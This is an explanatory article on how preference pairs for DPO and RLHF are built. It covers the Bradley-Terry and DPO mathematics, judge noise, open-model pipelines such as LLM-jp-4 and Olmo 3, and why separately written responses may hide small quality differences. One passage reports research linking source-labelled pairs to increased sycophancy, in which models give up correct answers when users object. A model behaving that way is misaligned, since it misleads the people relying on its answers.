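# Separately written response pairs in preference data, and whether models learn small quality differences from them

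## What does a model learn from a pair of responses?

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, using a vast body of writing, until it can continue almost any passage. They then turn it into an assistant in two more stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates good answers to sample requests. In preference training, a person or another model picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to produce responses like the one picked. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write that comparisons are practical because relative judgments of quality are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

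In most preference datasets, the two responses in a pair were written separately. They therefore differ in wording, length and layout as well as in quality, and a single preference label covers all these differences. Most of the experiments that bear directly on whether a model can still learn small quality differences from such data date from 2024 and 2025 and used models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial systems.

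### Scores behind the choices

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked by an annotator as better (the winning response) and the other as worse (the losing response). Many papers call them "chosen" and "rejected" instead. The policy is the language model being trained. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy maps states to actions. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), for instance, treats the prompt as the state and the response as the action. The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training, and the training methods described here penalise the policy for moving far from it. A reward model is another network that takes a prompt and one response and outputs a numerical quality score.

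Annotators supply winners and losers, not scores, so training needs a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. Each response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and the probability that response 1 beats response 2 is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

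P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns the difference between two responses' scores into the probability that one is chosen over the other. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 0.5 gives about 62%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the scores as latent strengths that the observed choices reflect with some noise. Developers fit a reward model by making the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice they minimise −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the winning response and y_l the losing one. The difference r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) is called the reward margin.

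The Bradley-Terry model's predictions depend only on differences between scores. Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt leaves each predicted probability unchanged, so a score of 3 is meaningless without the scores of other responses to that prompt. The model also makes the strong assumption that quality can be measured on a single scale. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) show that if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the model requires A to beat C about 78% of the time. Real judges' choices may not fit this pattern, for example if they attend to accuracy in one comparison and to tone in another.

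### The DPO loss

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older method, has two steps. Developers fit a reward model, then use reinforcement learning to raise the policy's scores, minus a penalty for distance from the reference model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the policy that would solve the penalised problem perfectly, which has a known form:

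π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In words, the ideal policy π* takes the reference model's probability for each response and scales it up or down according to the score. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) is a total over all possible responses that makes the probabilities add up to one. Z(x) is too expensive to estimate in practice. But the equation can run backwards, from policy to score:

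r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The troublesome term depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, and Bradley-Terry subtracts one score from the other, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss that involves only the policy and the reference model:

L = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

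- π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x, and θ stands for the parameters that training adjusts.
- π_ref(y | x) is the same probability under the reference model, which never changes.
- Each logarithm of a ratio is the amount by which a response's log-probability has changed since preference training began, if the policy started as a copy of the reference model.
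- β converts those changes into scores. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.
- σ turns the reward margin into the probability of the recorded choice, and −log makes the loss small when that probability is high. Training minimises the average over all pairs.

Before the first update, the policy is identical to the reference model, so the margin is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of the winning response by 2 and lowers that of the losing response by 3. The policy is now about seven times as likely as before to produce the winning response and about a twentieth as likely to produce the losing one. With β at 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, and the loss is −log σ(0.5), about 0.47.

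Suppose instead that both log-probabilities have fallen, the winner's by 3 and the loser's by 8. The margin is 0.1 × (−3 + 8) = 0.5, and the loss is again about 0.47 because it depends only on the difference between the two changes. Yet the policy has become twenty times less likely to produce the response that the annotator preferred. Researchers call this kind of fall in the winner's probability "likelihood displacement".

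Each update pushes the winner's log-probability up and the loser's down, with a shared weight that shrinks as the margin grows. Pairs that the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore contribute little. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weight, their summarisation model produced long runs of the word "when". Both pushes act on the same parameters, so they can interfere, and the winner's probability can fall even though one of the pushes acts to raise it.

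A response's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the words and word fragments that the model produces one at a time. The loss does not identify which tokens decided the verdict, so an update raises the probability of every token in the winning response, given the text before it, and lowers that of every token in the losing one, including tokens that had no effect on the verdict.

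### A small difference, and a pair that hides it

For example, a prompt might ask, "When did Apollo 11 land on the Moon, and who stayed in orbit?" One response is "Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969, while Michael Collins stayed in orbit." The other is identical except that it gives the year as 1968, which is wrong. This quality difference is small because the responses are equally good in every other respect and the error takes up little of the text. A small difference can still be clear. Here, anyone who knows the date will choose the first response every time.

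Pairs this closely matched are rare unless someone makes them deliberately. If another writer produced the losing response from the prompt alone, it might read, "Collins remained in the command module as his two crewmates touched down in July 1968." The error is the same, but the order of the facts, the level of detail and nearly all the words also differ. These are incidental differences, which give no reason to prefer either response.

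Two responses are separately written if, given the prompt, neither depends on the other. Zhang and Ranganath build this into their formal description of preference data, in which a prompt x comes first, followed by one response from a distribution p(y₀ | x), another from a distribution p(y₁ | x), and a label that depends on all three. The responses may still resemble each other because they answer the same prompt. They may also come from the same writer, and Zhang and Ranganath note that in existing open datasets both often come from one model. In a rewritten pair, by contrast, someone edits y₀ to make y₁, so the distribution of y₁ is p(y₁ | x, y₀). In a shared-prefix pair, both responses continue the same opening text.

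Whether a response is on-policy doesn't determine whether it was written separately from its partner. On-policy responses are samples from the model in training, and off-policy responses come from any other source, such as human writers, another model or an old public dataset. Two fresh samples from the policy make a pair that is on-policy and separately written. Two answers written independently by human experts are also separately written, but off-policy. If an editor corrects a sample from the policy, the result is a rewritten pair with one on-policy response and one off-policy response.

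In practice, the distinction between on-policy and off-policy data is not always clear. Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024) explain in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO trains on an existing dataset and does not require the policy to generate anything during training. Reinforcement learning researchers call this offline training, and reserve "online" for methods that collect new comparisons as the model changes. Pairs that developers sample from the policy just before offline training are on-policy at the first update and slightly less so after each update, though papers commonly still call them on-policy. Pairs from a public dataset are off-policy from the start. Rafailov and colleagues reduced this mismatch by first fine-tuning the reference model on the winning responses, which brought it closer to whatever had produced the data.

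### How researchers score the trained models

Three tests recur in the experiments on preference pairs. AlpacaEval 2 has a judge model compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and its length-controlled win rate estimates how often the model would win if the answers were equally long. Arena-Hard makes a similar comparison on 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. MixEval-Hard consists of 1,000 hard questions with known answers, so it doesn't use preferences. Its makers chose the questions from older tests to resemble those that people ask on the web.

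AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length because judge models favour long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or to be detailed, and compared the results with its ordinary answers. Its raw win rate was 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed. They then fitted a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model's identity, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, and set the length term to zero. This changed the win rates to 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction reduces the effect of length but doesn't remove it. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), a single 8-billion-parameter model scored between 23% and 29% on the corrected measure when the researchers changed only the length they requested. A gain of a few points on AlpacaEval 2 can therefore still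 come from length.

Arena-Hard guards against bias from the order in which answers are shown. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, had the judge model compare each pair of answers in both orders and score each comparison on a five-point preference scale. A second version of the test consists mainly of coding and mathematics, so scores on the two versions are not comparable. The choice of judge can also bias the results. *RLBFF* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 rates models from OpenAI, its own developer, substantially higher than other strong models. MixEval-Hard is less exposed to this bias because Ni, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *MixEval*, grade against known answers. They still use a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to identify the chosen option in multiple-choice questions and score the free-form answers. Relying on known answers also means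 that the test measures knowledge and reasoning more than the quality of a long, open-ended reply.

The makers of all three tests reported correlations of 0.96 or more with the Chatbot Arena ranking. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) repeated the check on 23 models in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* and found lower correlations: 0.905 for Arena-Hard, 0.816 for MixEval-Hard and 0.746 for the length-controlled AlpacaEval. Even these figures overstate how useful the tests are for experiments on preference pairs, which typically compare two copies of one model that differ only in their training data. The 23 models differed far more, ranging from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma to Gemini 2.0 Flash.

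Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, measured how much a judge's verdicts vary when it grades the same answers repeatedly. She ran GPT-4.1 three times on one set of answers to the second version of Arena-Hard, and the total scores were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5. A one-point gain between two training methods is therefore within the judge's own noise. Individual verdicts varied much more, with an average of 21.2% of prompts changing between a win, a tie and a loss from one run to another. Most of these changes occurred where the judge's preference was weak. Of the prompts it had scored as exact ties, 43.4% changed on a rerun, compared with about 5% of those where its preference was strongest. Developers also use judge models to label training pairs, and on this evidence the labels are least repeatable for pairs that the judge rates as nearly equal.

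## How do the usual pipelines produce the two responses?

A judge model, a person or a reward model can determine which response is preferred, or developers can decide in advance that one writer always beats another. Whatever the source of the labels, developers nearly always start from separately written responses. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about human annotation, AI labelling and rejection sampling.

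### Human comparison

OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an early version of the method. The researchers sampled both responses in each pair from a single policy and paid people to compare them. In many pairs the two responses were similar, and labellers often disagreed about these pairs even when they understood the task the same way and tried to be consistent.

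In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers chatted with an AI system and saw two possible responses at each of its turns. The responses could come from the same model or two different ones. The worker picked the more helpful and honest response and continued the conversation from there, so a conversation with five model turns could yield five pairs. The two responses in a pair share the earlier conversation as their prompt but are worded independently.

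Some workers did red-teaming instead, trying to provoke harmful behaviour. They picked the more harmful response, so their pick is the losing response when the data is used to train a harmless model. Even in ordinary conversations, workers combined several criteria into a single choice. Anthropic told them that lying isn't helpful, but each worker still had to decide how to weigh a small inaccuracy against a fuller answer.

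Labellers for OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, gave each output an overall score from 1 to 7 and then ranked all the outputs for the prompt, as *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) explains. One screenshot of the interface has places for ranks from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). A ranking of five responses without ties contains ten pairs. Ranking uses the labeller's reading time efficiently, but the resulting pairs mix large and small quality differences. The first response may be far better than the fifth but barely better than the second. Once developers turn the ranking into preference pairs, each pair records only which response ranked higher.

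Meta collected over a million comparisons for Llama 2, in 14 weekly batches. It drew the two responses from different variants of the model and varied the sampling temperature. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable, so the responses vary more. Annotators recorded how strongly they preferred the response they chose, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better" or "unsure".

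Meta kept improving the model during this work and used the newer versions to write later responses. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the share of near-ties rose dramatically from batch to batch, while strong preferences became rarer, because annotators increasingly had to choose between two equally good responses. Nothing in the procedure made the wording converge as the quality did. Better models therefore left annotators with smaller quality differences to find in texts that still differed freely in other ways. (For Llama 3, Meta also had annotators edit some responses, which produces rewritten pairs.)

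Researchers still collect separately written responses for people to compare, especially in languages with little preference data. *IndoPref* (2025), an Indonesian dataset, contains 4,099 comparisons between responses from five models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B.

### AI feedback

An AI-feedback pipeline replaces the human annotator with a language model. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published in 2022, is the best-known early example. In its comparison stage, a model writes two responses to the same prompt, each without seeing the other. A feedback model reads both, together with a written principle such as a request to choose the less harmful response, and picks one. In an earlier stage, a model criticises and revises its own responses, but the developers used those revisions for supervised fine-tuning, not in preference pairs.

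In UltraFeedback, a public dataset from 2023, several models answer each prompt. A judge model scores the responses, and developers then pair a higher-scoring one with a lower-scoring one. The two responses often come from different models, so they can differ wherever those models' habits do, such as in length, use of headings, opening phrases, and willingness to refuse.

In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) sampled one response from Gemma 2 9B and one from Mistral 7B for each of 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. A reward model then chose the winner, which was Gemma's response in roughly 70% of the pairs. A reader who recognised Gemma's style and always voted for it would therefore match about 70% of the labels without judging the quality of any response.

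### Selecting the best and the worst

Developers who have a reward model or a cheap judge can sample more responses than they need and keep only some of them. This is the idea behind rejection sampling. Statistical Rejection Sampling Optimization, one such method, samples candidate responses from the fine-tuned model and keeps each with probability

e^((r(x, y) − r_max)/β)

Here r(x, y) is the response's score, r_max is the highest score among the candidates, and β has the same role as in DPO. If β is 0.5, the method always keeps the highest-scoring response and keeps one that scores 1 point lower about 14% of the time. The formula comes from the derivation of DPO, where the ideal policy π* multiplies the reference model's probabilities by e^(r/β). Discarding responses at these rates has nearly the same effect, so the remaining responses resemble samples from π*. A reward model then labels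 pairs of these responses.

West-of-N samples N responses to a prompt, scores them all, and pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. Many later pipelines do the same, using either a reward model or a judge model to score the responses.

Pairing the best response with the worst increases the reward margin. Suppose the scores of a model's responses to a prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The average difference is then about 1.13 points between two random responses, 2.06 between the best and worst of four, and 2.33 between the best and worst of five.

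The selection also makes the two scores dependent. If the best of four responses scores 6, the worst can't score more than 6. But the pair is still separately written in the sense used here, because the selection happens after all four responses are written. The model couldn't see the first response when it wrote the third, so it could not have kept the first response's structure and changed only a mistaken date.

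Selecting the best and worst of several responses can make the two texts less alike. If the scorer favours long answers, the best of four will tend to be among the longest and the worst among the shortest, and the gap in length will grow with the number of responses sampled. The measured difference in quality also tends to be larger than the true one, because the scorer is more likely than usual to have overrated the top response and underrated the bottom one.

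Huang and Goyal measured how far apart such texts are. They sampled five responses per prompt from a single model, kept the pair with the largest reward margin, and counted the token insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one response into the other. This edit distance averaged 427 tokens for Llama 2 7B, 370 for Gemma and 526 for Mistral. It averaged 542 for pairs with one response from Gemma and one from Mistral. The two versions of the Apollo 11 answer, which differ only in the year, are about one token apart.

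These figures depend partly on length, since long responses allow more edits. The mixed pairs also weren't selected by matching the best response with the worst, so the comparison between pairs from one model and pairs from two isn't exact. Still, Mistral's pairs show that two samples from one model can be almost as far apart as samples from two different models.

Sharing a writer had a clearer effect on how close the two responses were in probability. Huang and Goyal computed the log-probability of each response under Llama 2 7B, the model they planned to train. The two responses in a pair differed by an average of 32 when Llama 2 had written both, and by 226 in the mixed pairs. Differences in length contribute to these gaps, because each additional token lowers a response's log-probability. But when the model wrote both responses, both are texts it would plausibly produce, whereas a mixed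 pair may include a kind of text it would be unlikely to produce.

### Labels decided by the source

Developers don't need a judge if they know which of two sources writes better responses. They collect one response from each and always mark the stronger source's response as the winner. In Self-Play Fine-Tuning (SPIN), the winning responses come from an existing set of good answers, and the current model writes the losing ones, with new ones written by the updated model after each round of training. Jiang and colleagues made their original pairs for question answering and mathematics in a similar way, using the dataset's reference answer as the winner and the output of a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B as the loser. The model's answer was labeled the loser even if it was right.

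In a newer variant, a larger model writes every winning response and a smaller model from the same family writes every losing one. Geng and colleagues proposed this in 2025 under the name "delta learning". They hypothesize that a policy can learn from the difference in quality between the two responses even if neither is better than what the policy already writes.

These labels take little effort to produce but can be wrong for individual pairs, because the stronger model sometimes gives the worse answer. Huang and Goyal relabelled their Gemma and Mistral pairs so that Gemma's response was always the preferred one. About 30% of the labels then contradicted the reward model, and the average reward margin fell from 0.020 to 0.010, although the texts had not changed.

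There is also a systematic problem, which Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, express as a formula. Take any incidental feature, such as bullet points. Let p_c be the share of the stronger model's responses that have the feature and p_r the share of the weaker model's. They assume that the models write independently, which is the usual arrangement. Now suppose that someone tries to guess each winner from this feature alone, choosing the response that has it and tossing a coin if both or neither do. When p_c is the larger share, the guess is correct with probability

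1/2 + (p_c − p_r)/2

If the stronger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the weaker one in 30%, the guesser is right 75% of the time. In 56% of pairs only the winner has bullet points. In another 38% the responses match on this feature, and the coin gets half of those right, which adds 19%. (If the weaker model uses the feature more often, the guesser does equally well by choosing the response without it.)

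More prompts do not remove this bias, because the gap between 80% and 30% is a real difference between the models, not a sampling error. The bias can remain even if the gap averages out to zero across the dataset. Suppose the stronger model uses headings in 90% of its mathematics answers and 10% of its coding answers, while the weaker model does the reverse. If the dataset has equal numbers of mathematics and coding prompts, headings do not predict the winner overall. But the policy can tell mathematics from code, and it can learn that 90% of mathematics answers with headings are winners, as are 90% of coding answers without them.

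Pipelines with many models weaken this link because a given model writes some winning responses and some losing ones, so its habits appear on both sides. Curci and colleagues show that the bias disappears entirely only if the feature is unrelated to quality across the whole pool. If stronger models generally write longer answers, length will still predict the label, however many models are used.

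### What recent open models do

The companies behind most leading systems do not publish full details of their training data, so evidence on current practice comes mainly from open projects. Two detailed examples are LLM-jp-4, a family of Japanese models from October 2026, and Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in late 2025. Both rely on separately written responses but obtain them in different ways.

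Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, describe a best-against-worst pipeline:

- The fine-tuned model writes four responses to each prompt, at a temperature of 1.0. At each step it samples from the most probable tokens that together account for 95% of the probability. This randomness is necessary, since a model that always chose its most probable token would write the same response four times.
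- A judge model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, scores each response for helpfulness from 1 to 10. For prompts about safety it uses a separate scale from 1 to 5.
- The highest-scoring response becomes the winner and the lowest-scoring one the loser. If several responses tie for the lowest score, up to two of them can serve as losers in separate pairs.
- A helpfulness pair stays in the dataset only if the winner scores above 6 and leads by at least 2 points. A safety pair needs a winner above 3 and a lead of at least 1.
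- The developers drop any pair in which one final answer is more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

LLM-jp-4 writes out its reasoning before it answers, at low, medium or high effort. The developers told the judge not to penalise differences in the length of this reasoning and to score mainly the final answer. But DPO trains on the whole response, so most of the tokens it trains on may belong to the reasoning.

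Two versions of Olmo 3 used DPO. One of them, Think, writes out its reasoning, and its developers labelled all its preference data according to which model wrote each response. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), they used 200,000 prompts and had Alibaba's Qwen3 32B write every winning response. Qwen3 0.6B, which has about one fiftieth as many parameters, wrote every losing one. An UltraFeedback-style pipeline needs many models to choose from, and few open models at the time produced visible reasoning. The developers filtered the winning responses for unsuitable topics and for mentions of the wrong model's identity, but left the losing ones unfiltered because their flaws might provide a useful contrast. *Olmo 3* cites SmolLM3, also an open model from 2025, as an earlier example of pairing responses from models of unequal reasoning ability.

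In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) report that the Instruct version, which answers directly, uses 125,000 pairs labelled by source, 125,000 pairs drawn from a pool of 23 open models and judged by GPT-4.1, and 10,000 pairs from multi-turn conversations. They link the source-labelled pairs to most of an increase in sycophancy, the tendency to abandon a correct answer when a user objects, although almost none of the pairs involve a user objecting to a fact.

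The developers first built the judged pairs by updating the pipeline from earlier models with a better judge and better response writers, but the new data brought no improvement. They suspected that the responses were now all so good that the winners and losers hardly differed in quality. So they had weak models write some of the responses to each prompt and chose the worst response as the loser. For the conversations, they kept the earlier turns identical and varied only the final response, so that a good early turn could not compensate for a bad later one. A stronger and a weaker model still wrote the final responses separately.

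Before filtering, the winning response was at least 538 tokens longer in a fifth of the judged pairs, and at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the source-labelled ones. The developers separately limited the difference to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn data. LLM-jp-4's rule limits the ratio of the lengths instead, so the two rules treat some pairs differently. Responses of 500 and 700 tokens meet the ratio limit but not the 100-token limit, while responses of 50 and 100 tokens meet only the 100-token limit. Both rules control one incidental difference, length, and leave wording, layout and the order of points unchanged.

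Both projects also exclude many small differences in quality. LLM-jp-4's developers discard helpfulness pairs whose scores are less than 2 points apart, and Olmo 3's developers deliberately lower the quality of the losing response. This is a sensible reaction to the near-ties that Meta found in its later batches, especially since Yorke's reruns showed how unstable a judge's verdicts on such pairs can be. But it leaves few training examples in which one good answer is slightly better than another. Some small differences will still pass the filter, since a judge might deduct several points for one wrong date.

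### Why developers keep writing responses separately

The most obvious reason to sample the two responses separately is that rewriting one takes extra work, but for machine-written data this is probably not decisive. Jiang and colleagues, who rewrote responses with GPT-4, describe the extra computation as minimal, and they got comparable results with a weaker open model, Llama 3 70B. The extra work matters more when people do it. An annotator can choose between two finished answers much faster than they can correct one, and to correct it they need to know exactly what is wrong. When the responses are sampled separately, the flaws appear on their own and the annotator only has to notice which response is worse.

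Separate sampling is also easy to run on many processors at once, because no response has to wait for another, whereas an editor can't start until the first text is complete. Four responses to a prompt form six possible pairs and five form ten, while pairing a response with its edits takes one new text for each pair. A developer who already samples and scores several responses gets the pairs with almost no extra work.

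Huang and Goyal point out that developers can reuse a dataset of other models' responses to train any new policy, without more sampling or labelling. Developers can also change how they pair the responses without generating new text. Five stored responses from each of two models give 25 possible pairs with one response from each model, and Huang and Goyal used pools like this to test a different rule for choosing pairs. Rewritten pairs can be reused too, but they are harder to recombine because each edit belongs to the response it started from.

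The best argument for sampling from the policy itself is that the samples show the model's typical output. If a model often invents references or misreads a certain kind of question, some of its sampled responses will contain those errors, and training can lower their probability. Edited responses and samples from another model may instead contain errors the policy would never make. Developers therefore lose more of this advantage the more freely they reuse a dataset across policies.

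The LLM-jp-4 developers gave up some of that reuse by building a separate dataset for each model, with 154,561 pairs from the responses of their 8-billion-parameter model and 144,131 pairs from those of their 32-billion-parameter model. Using their own models' responses also fitted their licensing policy, which rules out training data from models whose terms restrict the development of competitors.

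## Why might separately written responses hide small differences in quality?

Jiang and colleagues argue that separate sampling makes small differences in quality harder to learn, because the two responses correlate only weakly and much of the difference between them is style. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls this a credit assignment problem, because the label doesn't identify which of many differences it was given for. Image generators have the same problem. According to *Di3PO* (2026), two images made from different random seeds also differ in background and lighting, so a model being trained to produce legible lettering may learn to prefer certain compositions instead.

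A simple statistical model shows how large the effect could be and which assumptions it depends on.

### Incidental differences as noise

Take one incidental trait with a numerical value, such as formality. Let s² be its variance from response to response, and r the correlation between the two responses in a pair. The difference between the two then has variance

s² + s² − 2rs² = 2s²(1 − r)

If r is 0, the variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances. As r approaches 1, the responses have nearly the same amount of the trait, so the difference approaches 0.

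Suppose one response is better by 0.2, the trait is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 (s = 1), and the judge always picks the response with the higher total of quality and trait. The better response wins unless the other response's trait value is more than 0.2 higher. If the two responses' traits are uncorrelated (r = 0), the difference between them has a standard deviation of 1.41, and the better response wins about 55.6% of the time. If r is 0.95, the standard deviation falls to 0.32, and the better response wins about 73.7% of the time.

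If only the trait mattered, each response would win half the time. Quality changes the verdict only when the trait favours the worse response by less than 0.2, which happens in 5.6% of pairs when r is 0 and in 23.7% when r is 0.95.

If quality made no difference, the win rate over n pairs would vary around 50% with a standard error of 0.5/√n. It takes about 320 pairs for a true win rate of 55.6% to be two standard errors from 50%, and about 18 pairs for a true win rate of 73.7%.

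This is a special case of a formula that psychologists have used since 1927. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, wanted to place handwriting samples and children's drawings on a scale of excellence using only people's choices between them. *Three Psychophysical Laws* gives the formula in full:

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the positions of the two items on the scale, and σ₁ and σ₂ measure how much an observer's impression of each one fluctuates. x₁₂ is the observed win rate converted into standard deviations. If σ₁ and σ₂ both equal s, the square root becomes s√(2(1 − r)), as in the example.

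Thurstone's r describes the observer's impressions, not the items. It is positive when a judge in a generous mood overrates both samples, and negative when a good sample makes the one beside it look worse by contrast. Thurstone set r to 0 for complex items such as handwriting. He suspected, but had not tested, that the contrast effect is strongest when nothing else distracts the observer. If he was right, a judge who compares two nearly identical texts may notice their one difference more easily than the variance formula implies.

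The gap between 320 and 18 pairs depends on the judge being perfectly consistent, and Yorke's reruns showed that real judges are not. In the Bradley-Terry model, a response's combined lead in quality and trait determines only its probability of winning. The table shows how many pairs are needed to distinguish the better response's win rate from 50% at two standard errors.

| What decides the verdict | r = 0 | r = 0.95 |
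|---|---|---|
| Quality and one trait, with a consistent judge | 320 | 18 |
| Quality and one trait, with Bradley-Terry randomness | 760 | 420 |
| Quality and ten independent traits, with Bradley-Terry randomness | 3,600 | 590 |

When only one trait varies and the judge is inconsistent, matching the texts reduces the number of pairs needed by less than half, because most of the noise comes from the judge and matching doesn't remove it. The reduction grows again when the responses differ in many ways the judge cares about, as texts of several hundred words probably do.

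A correlation of 0.95 is also optimistic. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built four datasets from the same 32,000 prompts and measured the overlap in each pair as the number of tokens found in both responses divided by the number found in either. Overlap averaged 43% when GPT-4 Turbo had rewritten a Llama 3 8B response, 39% for two separate samples from Llama 3 8B, and 18% for responses from other models. Token overlap is not the same as the correlation of a trait, but these figures suggest that ordinary rewriting leaves many incidental differences and that two samples from one model already have a lot in common.

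### Paired experiments and shared randomness

Experimenters have long used the same arithmetic. To test a cholesterol drug, they can measure each patient before and after treatment instead of comparing treated patients with other people, so that stable differences between patients, such as age, cancel out. A related method, blocking, compares only subjects that are alike in some respect. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) applies this idea to reasoning. In its second phase of training, both responses in a pair follow the same strategy, and usually one is a refined version of the other, so the preference reflects how well the model carried out the strategy rather than which strategy it chose.

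In computer simulation, the equivalent is the method of common random numbers. A researcher comparing two ways of staffing a bank can send the same simulated customers, at the same times, to both. *Cord* (2026), which concerns language models that fill in masked tokens, gives a short proof that this helps. When one reward is subtracted from another, sharing the random numbers cancels the part that depends, on average, on those numbers alone. This lowers the variance of the difference by twice the variance of that part. In general, though, the method helps only if the random numbers move both results in the same direction, and it increases the variance if they move them in opposite directions.

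*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on language models. A model samples each token by combining its probabilities with random numbers, and the researchers gave both models in a comparison the same random numbers. On multiple-choice questions in computer science, they needed 40% fewer samples to estimate the gap between two small Llama models equally accurately. The reduction reached 75% for very similar models, but there was almost none for very different models because their scores were no longer correlated.

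They also worked out what happens when a judge compares single answers. Suppose one model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 40% of the time and another 50% of the time. If they sample independently, the stronger model wins 30% of comparisons, the weaker one wins 20%, and the rest are ties. If they share random numbers, the stronger model wins 10%, the weaker one never wins, and 90% are ties. The stronger model leads by 10 points either way, but detecting that lead takes about 200 comparisons with independent samples and about 36 with shared random numbers. However, a developer who builds preference pairs with shared random numbers would have to discard the ties, which are most of the comparisons.

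Corvelo Benz and colleagues had GPT-4o judge responses to open-ended questions from six versions of Llama, including an 8-billion-parameter model and a copy compressed to 8-bit numbers. With independent samples, the original and the copy shared first place, with average win rates of 38.6% and 38.3%. With shared random numbers, the rates were 36.7% and 35.6%, and the original ranked first alone. This is close to the claim about preference pairs, since matching the responses revealed a small difference that independent samples had hidden. But shared randomness can change win rates even with unlimited data, so the two methods don't measure exactly the same thing.

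In *Scoring What Matters*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) match responses even more closely when they compare versions of one model. Their sampler often makes two versions produce exactly the same response, which doesn't affect the difference between their scores, so no one has to score it. In tests with two small models, this removed 56% and 90% of the scoring left after reusing scores for repeated responses. A developer who also wants to know the base model's absolute quality has to score everything.

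The variance formula describes differences that vary from pair to pair, so it misses the risk that an editor may introduce the same difference every time. If an editor always adds a closing sentence, that trait has no variance, yet it identifies the winner in every pair. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 Turbo corrects a count of Paris restaurants from two to three, but also adds a remark, unrelated to the error, about the city's status as a culinary capital. A habit like this, repeated across a dataset, would be a worse problem than random noise.

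### What DPO does with each word

The label affects training through the gradient, the direction in which an update moves the model's parameters. For one pair, DPO moves them in the direction

β σ(−m) × [ Σ ∇ log π_θ(wₜ | x, w₍before t₎) − Σ ∇ log π_θ(lₜ | x, l₍before t₎) ]

Here m is the reward margin, wₜ and lₜ are the tokens at position t in the winning and losing responses, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters. Each sum covers every token in one response, and the factor in front is the same for every token.

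The two versions of the Apollo 11 answer both begin "Apollo 11 landed on 20 July". Each of these words follows the same text in both responses, so it contributes the same gradient to both sums, and the subtraction cancels it exactly. The responses diverge at the year, where the update makes the comparison the developer wants by raising the probability of "1969" and lowering that of "1968" after identical text.

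*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) analyzes the case where two responses differ only in their last token. The model's internal state is the same for both up to that point, so the gradients for all earlier tokens are equal and cancel out. The probabilities of those tokens may still change, because the update for the last token changes parameters that the model also uses to predict them.

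After the year, both answers continue with "while Michael Collins stayed in orbit". These words follow 1969 in one response and 1968 in the other, so the model's internal state differs slightly and the gradients from the shared words no longer cancel completely. The remainder is probably small for such a minor change. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TAB-PO*, call the problem "gradient dilution". They train models to extract structured records from text, where the correct and incorrect outputs may differ by a single label, and argue that much of DPO's update still goes to brackets, field names and other formatting. A close match therefore reduces the irrelevant part of the update but doesn't necessarily remove it.

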